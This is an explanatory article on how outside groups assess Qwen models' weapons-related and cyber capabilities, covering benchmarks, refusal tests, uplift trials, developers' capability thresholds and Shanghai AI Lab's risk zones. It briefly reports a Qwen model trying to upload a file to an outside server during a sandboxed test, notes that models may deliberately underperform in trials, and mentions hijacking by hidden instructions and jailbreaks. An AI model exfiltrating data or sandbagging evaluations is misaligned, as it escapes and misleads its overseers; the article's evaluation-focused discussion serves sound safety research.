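# Outside assessments of Qwen's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities

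## Qwen models and the tests used to assess them

Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Most are large language models, which take in text (some also take images and video) and write text or computer code. Alibaba has released most Qwen models as open weights, meaning it publishes their parameters, the numbers learned in training, and anyone can download, run and modify the models. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a review of Alibaba's disclosures by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, includes the company's count of over 300 million downloads and more than 100,000 derivative models around the launch of the Qwen3 series in April 2025.

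Skill in biology, chemistry and programming can be used for harm as well as good, and a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Research groups in China and the West have therefore tested whether Qwen models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer system. Alibaba itself publishes little on such tests. Stanford CRFM found no disclosed risk evaluation, outside evaluator or risk threshold for Qwen3. The model card for Qwen's largest open release, from August 2026, lists 31 benchmarks, none of which measures weapons-related science or attacks on computers.

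### The releases

In the name Qwen3-235B-A22B, "235B" means the model has 235 billion parameters in total, and "A22B" means it uses 22 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). "Max" marks Alibaba's top tier. "Thinking" marks a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a suffix such as 2507 gives the year and month (July 2025).

| Release | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
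| Qwen2.5-7B, 32B and 72B | September 2024 | Open |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 | March 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-8B, 32B and 235B-A22B | April 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Smaller Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, such as Qwen3.6-27B | 2026, before August | Open |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max | 2026, before August | Closed |
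| Qwen3.8-Max (download name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B), Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | By October 2026 | Open |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

The clearest record of which early Qwen versions outsiders examined comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested six Qwen models: the three Qwen2.5 sizes, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. All six were open and had no more than 72 billion parameters. For the next edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and the closed Qwen3-Max, and stopped adding new models on 31 January 2026. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that a later model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during Cohere's sandboxed test. This finding concerns the model's behaviour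 and has no direct bearing on its weapons knowledge or hacking skill.

Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model that anyone can download. The Max line began in January 2025, and Alibaba kept every earlier Max model behind its own service, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The summary of Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", implying that Alibaba usually released its best models openly. This is more accurate if "flagship" means the largest model of a generation. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the first Qwen3 models to April 2025, and the largest of those, with 235 billion parameters, was open. The closed Qwen3-Max, with over a trillion parameters, followed in September, the date on Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025). A second DeepLearning.AI article, *Qwen3.7-Max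 Adds Speed and Power*, accordingly dates the closing of top-tier Qwen models to late 2025. Alibaba also plans to open smaller Qwen4 models, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

The name "Qwen3.8-Max" refers to more than one version of the model. Alibaba launched it as a hosted service on 3 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026), and released the weights within about a week. The hosted version accepts images, has built-in tools and handles a million tokens of input by default. The downloadable version handles only text, has a native limit of 262,144 tokens (which users can extend) and always reasons before answering. On 2 September, Alibaba upgraded the hosted model with further training for coding and office work, according to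 TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). Anyone who tests "Qwen3.8-Max" through Alibaba's service after that date may be testing a somewhat different model from the one people downloaded in August.

A model's settings also affect its scores, sometimes more than its version does. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, and Shanghai AI Lab tested the same weights both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 68.2 per cent with reasoning and 53.5 without. On a 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 76.7 with reasoning and 33.3 without. Tests run without reasoning will therefore make the model look much weaker than it is for a user who turns reasoning on.

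The family has also improved very fast. In the same Shanghai tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.0 on GPQA Diamond. Two years after that model's release, Qwen's card for Qwen3.8-Max lists a score of 92.6. The testers and set-ups differed, but that does not explain a gap of forty points. GPQA is not a weapons test, but it would be odd if knowledge of ordinary biology and chemistry had grown this much while hazardous knowledge had not. A reassuring result for a 2025 Qwen model is therefore little reassurance about a 2026 one.

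### Capability, safeguards and risk

Outside assessments of Qwen measure capability and safeguards, which readers often confuse. Capability is the most a model can do, whether or not it would normally refuse. A safeguard is anything that stops the model from giving harmful help, such as training to refuse or an external filter that screens requests and replies.

Suppose model A, an invented example, answers 85 of 100 weapons-related questions correctly and refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. Model B, also invented, answers 28 correctly, where blind guessing among four options would give 25, and refuses no harmful requests. On a refusal test, B looks alarming and A looks exemplary, even though B's answers are mostly wrong and someone who followed them would waste a good deal of time. A could give useful answers to harmful requests, and only its refusals prevent this.

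The protection A's refusals give depends on where the model runs. On its own servers, a company can add filters, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It can do none of this once A's weights are on someone else's computer, where the new owner can train the refusals away and leave most of the knowledge in place, while B would still lack that knowledge. For open weights, a capability score therefore deserves far more weight than a refusal score, and a single rating that combines the two could give A and B the same grade.

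Risk depends on a model's capability and safeguards, and also on who is using it, what other resources they have and what they are trying to do. Shanghai AI Lab bases its risk judgements on three elements: the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. A test measures at most the capability. Judgements about the other two rely on arguments about the world, and usually have the least evidence behind them. Western developers have to make the same kind of argument when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

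### Tests of knowledge and laboratory skill

The easiest test to run is a set of multiple-choice questions. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and every model can be given the same questions, so results are easy to compare across developers and years. The standard example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and the score is the percentage answered correctly. It had no human baseline (the score of people, usually experts, on the same test) when it was released, but developers have since used a figure of roughly 60 per cent for experts on the biology questions.

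WMDP is a proxy test because it leaves out the most sensitive material and asks about closely related knowledge instead. A high score shows that a model has the background knowledge a weapons-maker would need, but not that it could produce a working plan without answer options to choose from, or that a reader could carry one out. A low score is more informative, provided the model answered as well as it could, because a model that fails the background questions is unlikely to manage the harder parts. Some models refuse hazardous questions even in multiple-choice form, and a tester who marks those refusals as errors mistakes a safeguard for a lack of knowledge.

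A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Developers can check for this by searching their training data for test items. Stanford CRFM found that Alibaba had reported such overlap for the earlier Qwen2 but not for Qwen3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high Qwen3 score on an old public benchmark comes from memorization.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse (2024), is also multiple-choice but closer to biologists' everyday work. Its more than 2,400 questions cover tasks such as reading figures, searching databases, handling DNA and protein sequences and planning cloning experiments. A model may decline a question for lack of information, so FutureHouse reports accuracy both on all questions and on those attempted. Human experts also took the test and scored 79 per cent on the sequence questions. None of the questions are about weapons, but the test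 is relevant to a risk assessment because the same skills are useful in both legitimate and dangerous laboratory work. For the same reason, a developer of scientific software would also want a high score.

Troubleshooting tests measure practical knowledge that is harder to find in books. Experienced scientists learn much of it at the bench, and a novice who lacks it gets stuck. A tester gives the model a laboratory procedure that contains a fault and asks what went wrong. Shanghai AI Lab says it uses such tests because a model that can find experimental errors could significantly lower the technical barriers to weapons development. BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, consists of published protocols, each with one inserted mistake that would make the experiment fail. The model must identify the mistake in its own words, and a second model judges the answer. Human experts found the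 mistake about 38 per cent of the time.

A model that scores above 38 per cent has found planted errors in written text more often than busy specialists did. This is described as having "surpassed human experts", but it doesn't show that the model could run a laboratory. The errors that ruin real experiments include dirty glassware and badly calibrated machines, which don't appear in the protocol. Some Western developers have tried to test for errors more like these. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists TroubleshootingBench among the tests they report, with questions drawn from scientists' own experience of laboratory errors. Even in that test, the model reads a description written by a person who has already noticed what was worth describing.

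Language is another gap, and an awkward one for Qwen, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects. Some technical knowledge exists mainly outside English. The industry body behind Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that English-only tests may for that reason understate what a model can bring up. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

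### Refusal tests

In refusal tests, the tester sends the model requests it should decline and counts how often it does. SOSBench (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 such requests in six fields, including biology and chemistry, based on laws and regulations on hazardous materials and practices. A second model judges whether each reply contains content that a safety policy would forbid. The score is the rate of harmful or safe replies, and there is no human baseline because the test does not measure a skill.

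A refusal test measures how a model responds to plain requests. It does not measure how the model responds when someone rewords the request, claims to be a vaccine researcher or uses one of the many known tricks for getting round refusals, which researchers call jailbreaks and test separately. It also does not measure whether the answers would be useful. A grader that checks for forbidden content will often mark a confident but wrong recipe as harmful, and Model B from the example above would fail SOSBench badly.

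Some assessors, such as Shanghai AI Lab, test a model's hazardous biological and chemical knowledge and its readiness to refuse improper requests under one heading. This is sensible for judging a finished product, but the two scores are better kept separate for an open-weight model.

### Cyber tests

Cyber tests have a great advantage over biological ones because the tester can let the model perform the task being tested. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Testers score it by checking whether the model retrieved the string, so they don't have to judge the quality of an essay.

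Most assessors use Cybench, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2024). It has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model types commands in a contained Linux machine and sees the results, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. For human comparison, Cybench uses the time the fastest competing team needed for each task, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. These times are more useful than an average expert score because they roughly indicate how hard each solved task was. However, they make human attackers look faster than is typical, since the fastest team in a competition is not a typical attacker.

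CyberSecEval 2, which Meta published in 2024, has separate parts that test whether a model complies with requests to misuse a code-running tool, how easily hidden instructions hijack it, and how often it wrongly refuses harmless security questions. The part that tests capability gives the model short programs with a deliberate weakness and asks for an input that triggers it, with partial credit for getting close. Code generates these programs afresh, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The programs are far smaller than real software, and there is no human baseline. A reported "CyberSecEval 2 score" may measure safeguards rather than capability, depending on which part it comes from.

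Liu and colleagues distinguish uplift, in which a person attacks with the model's help, from autonomy, in which the model carries out the attack from beginning to end. They use capture-the-flag tasks to assess uplift, reasoning that each task corresponds to a separate technical skill that an attacker needs. This is partly reasonable, but capture-the-flag tests do not involve a person, and uplift in the strict sense is how much more someone achieves with the model than with other available resources. A model that solves a puzzle alone may add nothing for an expert who could solve it anyway, or for a beginner who would not know which puzzle to give it.

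To assess autonomy, testers build larger environments such as cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a multi-step attack by finding a way in, moving from machine to machine and reaching a goal. PACEbench, by Liu and colleagues, takes a similar approach, using 32 environments in four scenarios to test whether a model can adapt to complex surroundings and defensive countermeasures. Success in a range is stronger evidence of autonomy than solving a series of puzzles, because the model has to keep a plan going and recover from its own mistakes. However, testers build ranges to be beatable, while real networks have years of accumulated oddities and often have people watching them.

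In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model with a perfect score on a different benchmark, which tests the skills needed to copy itself to other computers, would not necessarily be able to do so in the real world. High scores on Cybench call for the same caution.

A model's failure on a test is hard to interpret because the test may understate its ability. In a test where a model attacks a system, the result depends on the software that passes commands between them, the limits on time and tokens, and the number of attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers put into these things, and into prompts or extra training, to bring out a model's full ability. For DeepSWE 1.1, a programming test, Qwen's team ran models in two different software set-ups and reported each model's higher score. An outside group with a small budget may try only one set-up, once.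 Its result is then a lower bound on the model's ability and doesn't show how much more the model could do.

### Human uplift trials

Only one kind of test directly measures uplift, the difference that having the model makes to what a person can do. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet or other ordinary resources, set both the same task and compare the results.

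OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and fifty students did written tasks on the stages of making a biological threat, some using only the internet and others also using GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

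A trial with 25 people in each arm can easily miss a real effect, so such a result does not establish safety. The participants also did no laboratory work, so the study could not show whether better written answers would have led to better work in a laboratory. Trials that include laboratory work take weeks and need supervision, safe substitutes for dangerous materials and many volunteers, so assessors who want to compare dozens of models mostly use questions that a computer can mark.

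## Capability levels that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat as critical

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sets out capability levels and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. Most of these levels describe uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so a test score alone is not enough to determine whether a model has reached them.

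OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "critical" differently, and Anthropic has no level by that name. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and a High model already needs special safeguards. Google DeepMind calls each of its main thresholds a Critical Capability Level, but those for weapons and cyberattack are closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical.

### The levels and what follows from them

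The table paraphrases the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the 17 April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's levels date from April 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents the wording of OpenAI's levels alongside that of the other two companies.

| Developer and level | Who gets help | To do what |
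|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical High | Novices | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
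| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle |
| OpenAI, cyber High | Attackers in general | Scale up operations by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws |
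| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Attackers in general | Carry out high-impact attacks, with additional expected harm at severe scale |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Nobody need guide the model | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |

Each company measures uplift against a different baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its upper level. All three baselines are old, so a new model could count as giving uplift even if it offered nothing beyond last year's models.

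OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High models as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical models as those that could open new ones. A High model must have safeguards before release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A Critical model also needs them during development. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to choose a response in August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, tightened security, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It then released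 Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards for the lower capability level. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model weights. For the upper level, it plans to extend this protection to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying routes to a weapon.

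Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the upper level, for example, Anthropic recommends security that would hold against well-resourced thieves, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, but only for models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. Reaching a chemical or biological level would not trigger that promise.

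Anthropic also rewrote its upper level in May 2026. The older wording covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April, Anthropic had conceded in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its account of how it tested the model, that many models already did so on a literal reading. The new wording covers models that can replace a specialist of whom the world has perhaps a few hundred. Changing a threshold after models have literally met it looks bad, but the old threshold was a poor one because a good textbook also gives experts significant help.

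Google DeepMind requires an internal review before it widely releases a model at a Critical Capability Level. Its reviewers consider a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also recommends stronger security for the weights, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. It sets an alert threshold below each level to give early warning, much like Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line. The April version added a lower "tracked" level for help with CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, criticises the framework for not explaining the difference between the two.

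Under its rules, Google can also accept a model's risk partly because similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. It can relax security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the model's weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's policy has no capability level for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 described automated, sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues illustrate the effect with two models from April 2026, which testers had run on a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, and Anthropic's policy required nothing in response. Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily,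 but it had published no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

### How a developer decides that a model has reached a level

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, developers often begin with tests that could rule out a capability level. They choose tasks that a model at that level should be able to do, and set a score below which they can argue that the model hasn't reached it. A score above that threshold means only that this test can't rule the level out.

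OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four such tests for the High level of biological capability. For three of them, OpenAI set the threshold at about the score that the top fifth of human experts reached. For the fourth, a test of tacit knowledge, it used the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Line (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as correct (%) |
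|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

The last column is an upper bound, since a model that refused every question would score 100. The adjustment matters most for the tacit-knowledge test, where it moves Astra's score from well below the line to well above it. OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the line and treated Astra as High, but said that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

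To check whether Astra had reached its Critical level for biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how a mutation changes the way a protein works. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, as did a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. The result depends on these thresholds, which OpenAI calls provisional and set with the help of expert opinion.

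Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous work out of a model, can give more direct evidence than a quiz score. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of those flaws in training. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed later. Its experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and the model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This is close to the ability that the Critical level describes.

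Uplift trials are the most direct evidence, but few exist. In Anthropic's trials with experts, written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small and lacked confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises that it is in a trial.

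A developer that cannot rule out that a model has reached a level may apply that level's safeguards anyway, which is called a precautionary designation. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. A firmer finding may follow. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. By 1 September it believed that Astra had reached the level.

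A company that applies a precautionary label would rather risk overstating a model's capability than understating it. A model rated High in biology may therefore be unable to help a novice in practice, and a company that required proof would have left the same model unrated.

### Western models placed at each level

The list runs from May 2025 to September 2026. The rating for ChatGPT agent comes from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI says the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity dates from February 2026, which fits GPT-5.3-Codex, released that month.

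| Date | Model | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's lower chemical and biological level, as a precaution | Anthropic could not rule the level out; uplift trial at 1.82 times |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology | OpenAI had warned in June that its models were nearing the level |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI High, biology, as a precaution | Expert red-teaming; top marks on written biological-threat questions |
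| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's lower level | Uplift trial at 1.97 times; ruling out the upper level had become "less clear" |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, cyber | About 11 of 32 steps on the cyber range; no complete attack in 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's lower level, not the upper | No plan in testing was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed |
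| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI High, biology and cyber | "Modest" biological uplift; 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI High, cyber | OpenAI's cyber evaluations |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, cyber; High, biology, as a precaution | Working attacks on well-defended software; three of four biology tests above the line |

The range results for GPT-5.3-Codex come from Anterola and colleagues, and OpenAI may have relied on other evidence for its rating.

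Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for CBRN. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

### Why no single score marks the line

It would be convenient if a level corresponded to, say, 50 per cent on a virology test, since anyone could then check any model. Anterola and colleagues show why this fails for biology. They treat an attack as a chain of stages, from planning through obtaining materials to delivery, and multiply the chances of getting through each:

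P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

P is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, and each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing all the earlier ones. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting the plan right and a 10 per cent chance at each of two practical stages, so the whole attack succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time. A model that perfects the plan raises this to 1 per cent, and any further gain in planning knowledge adds nothing. A model that instead raises one practical stage from 10 to 50 per cent raises the chance of success to 2.5 per cent. Written tests mostly cover planning and some of the troubleshooting, so scores can keep rising while the chance of a successful attack barely increases.

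This is less comforting than it sounds, because some stages offer several routes and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. Laboratory automation and biological design software are also starting to weaken the practical barriers, so barriers that stop an attacker now may not do so in a few years.

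Models' test scores correspond poorly to the companies' capability levels. On the virology test, where experts average 22 per cent, GPT-4o scored about 30 and stayed below OpenAI's High level. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35, and Anthropic applied its lower level. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 42 on the same test, compared with about 38 for Opus 4.5, but seemed slightly less useful in the uplift trial. The samples were small, so this reversal proves little, but nobody could have predicted the trial result from the test scores.

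Cyber scores do not map directly to capability levels either, even though a model can attempt the attack itself in a test. Axios reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise in November 2025, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI did not treat a model as High for cyber capability until February 2026. On the 32-step range, raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

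Google DeepMind's level also depends on economics. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company worked with specialists to estimate what each step of past high-impact attacks cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. Benchmarks do not measure how many people would attack if attacks became cheaper.

### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can check and that apply to every company. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, then multiply the AI-assisted harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's own service, and less than 1 if only vetted customers have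 access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, whose safeguards users can remove.

They then work through an example for cyber. They estimate that making a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview publicly available would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, compared with about $500 billion of cybercrime without AI. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public availability. These amounts are illustrative at best, because the exposure factors are the researchers' own guesses and the calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. The reasoning about release depends on fewer guesses. If two developers have equally capable models and only one publishes its weights, that developer has exposed the public to more risk.

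Under the proposed minimum threshold for cyber, which does not rely on the dollar figures, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step attack with a budget of 100 million tokens. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, but with the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero.

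The threshold may also come late. The researchers justify it by noting that the first complete attacks, by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, coincided with OpenAI's judgement that a model had reached a meaningful level. But OpenAI had already treated a model as High in February, and if that model was GPT-5.3-Codex, it had never completed the attack.

For biology, they conclude that nobody can yet set such a threshold, because no test is hard enough for current models, accepted across the field and broad enough to cover the whole chain. They suggest that a future threshold might be, for example, a doubling of the estimated chance of success, with the gains concentrated in the practical stages. Experts would first have to estimate the gain at each of those stages, and no one has published such estimates.

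*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also ties the threshold to release, recommending that an open-weight model be judged by what a well-resourced user could get out of it through further training. An open model, such as most of the Qwen family, would then cross a given threshold at a lower published score than a closed one. Other considerations can justify more leniency. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies if, for instance, people can already get a substitute for one of them. Google DeepMind's allowance for similar public models follows the same logic. That allowance is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, each open model becomes a reason to publish the next, and the total risk can grow without any one company adding much.

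## Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and risk zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, which serve a similar purpose to Western developers' capability levels. It follows the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. In July 2025, the month the framework came out, Liu and colleagues applied it to 18 models, six of them Qwen. For cyber, biological and chemical risks, the boundary between green and yellow is a number, so anyone can tell from the published scores which side a model falls on.

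### From threat analysis to risk zone

The laboratory first describes the threat in terms of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In biology, the environment covers who is using the model and what facilities they have, from organisations with hundreds of researchers down to novices working at home. The three threat sources are easier access to known agents, modification of known agents to make them more harmful, and development of new ones.

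To assess the enabling capability, Liu and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from the first idea to the release and its aftermath. They then test scientific knowledge and troubleshooting, which experts expect to help an attacker. Scientific knowledge helps mostly with ideas and design, while troubleshooting helps mostly with making the weapon, where technical difficulties often stop attackers.

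The cyber analysis follows the same pattern. Its environments include anonymous criminal servers, networks of hijacked computers and secret state operations. Its threat sources range from criminals who want to attack more targets cheaply to state-backed groups.

A red line marks an outcome that the laboratory considers unacceptable, such as an AI system that can cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. A yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching such an outcome. Developers can routinely deploy a model in the green zone while monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

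To place a model in a risk zone, the laboratory converts the model's test results into safety scores, where higher means safer. On a test of ability, the score is 100 minus the percentage of correct answers or solved tasks. On a refusal test, it is the percentage of requests the model refuses. Where one yellow line covers several tests, the laboratory averages their scores, and a model whose average falls below the line may belong in the yellow zone.

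| Risk | Tests behind the safety score | Yellow line | Basis for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber uplift | Cybench | 60 | The laboratory's own test results |
| Cyber autonomy | PACEbench | 50 | The laboratory's own test results |
| Biological troubleshooting | BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA | 41.3 | Experts' average error rate |
| Biological knowledge | Two knowledge tests, two refusal tests | 55 | One measured and one assumed expert score, plus 80 per cent refusals |
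| Chemical knowledge | Three knowledge tests, two refusal tests | 51.3 | One measured and two assumed expert scores, plus 80 per cent refusals |

### Cyber results from July 2025

The laboratory gave each model one run at each of Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 30 messages and three submitted answers. It tested autonomy with its own benchmark, PACEbench, which then had 15 tasks that involved attacking realistic web systems. Nine tasks each involved a single known flaw, which between 28 and 86 per cent of human users on a training platform had exploited. Three others involved networks of several machines, and a further one required the model to break into a machine and use it to reach another. In the remaining two, a firewall protected the target.

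Models had up to five attempts at each PACEbench task. The single-flaw tasks and the firewall tasks each counted for 30 per cent of the total score, and the other two groups counted for 20 per cent each.

The table also includes four question-and-answer tests of security knowledge, which do not count towards the yellow lines. All scores are percentages. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is with step-by-step reasoning and the second without. The last column gives the best result among the 12 models from other developers.

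| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Human baseline | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 84.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 86.0 / 87.1 | 88.4 / 88.8 | None given | 94.6 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SecEval | 58.1 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 63.2 / 68.3 | 74.7 / 73.6 | None given | 78.5 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SecBench | 86.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 88.2 | 88.4 / 87.5 | 91.6 / 88.2 | None given | 92.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
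| OpsEval | 70.5 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 75.6 / 76.5 | 81.8 / 83.1 | None given | 90.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Cybench | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 5.0 | None given | 25.0 (DeepSeek-R1) |
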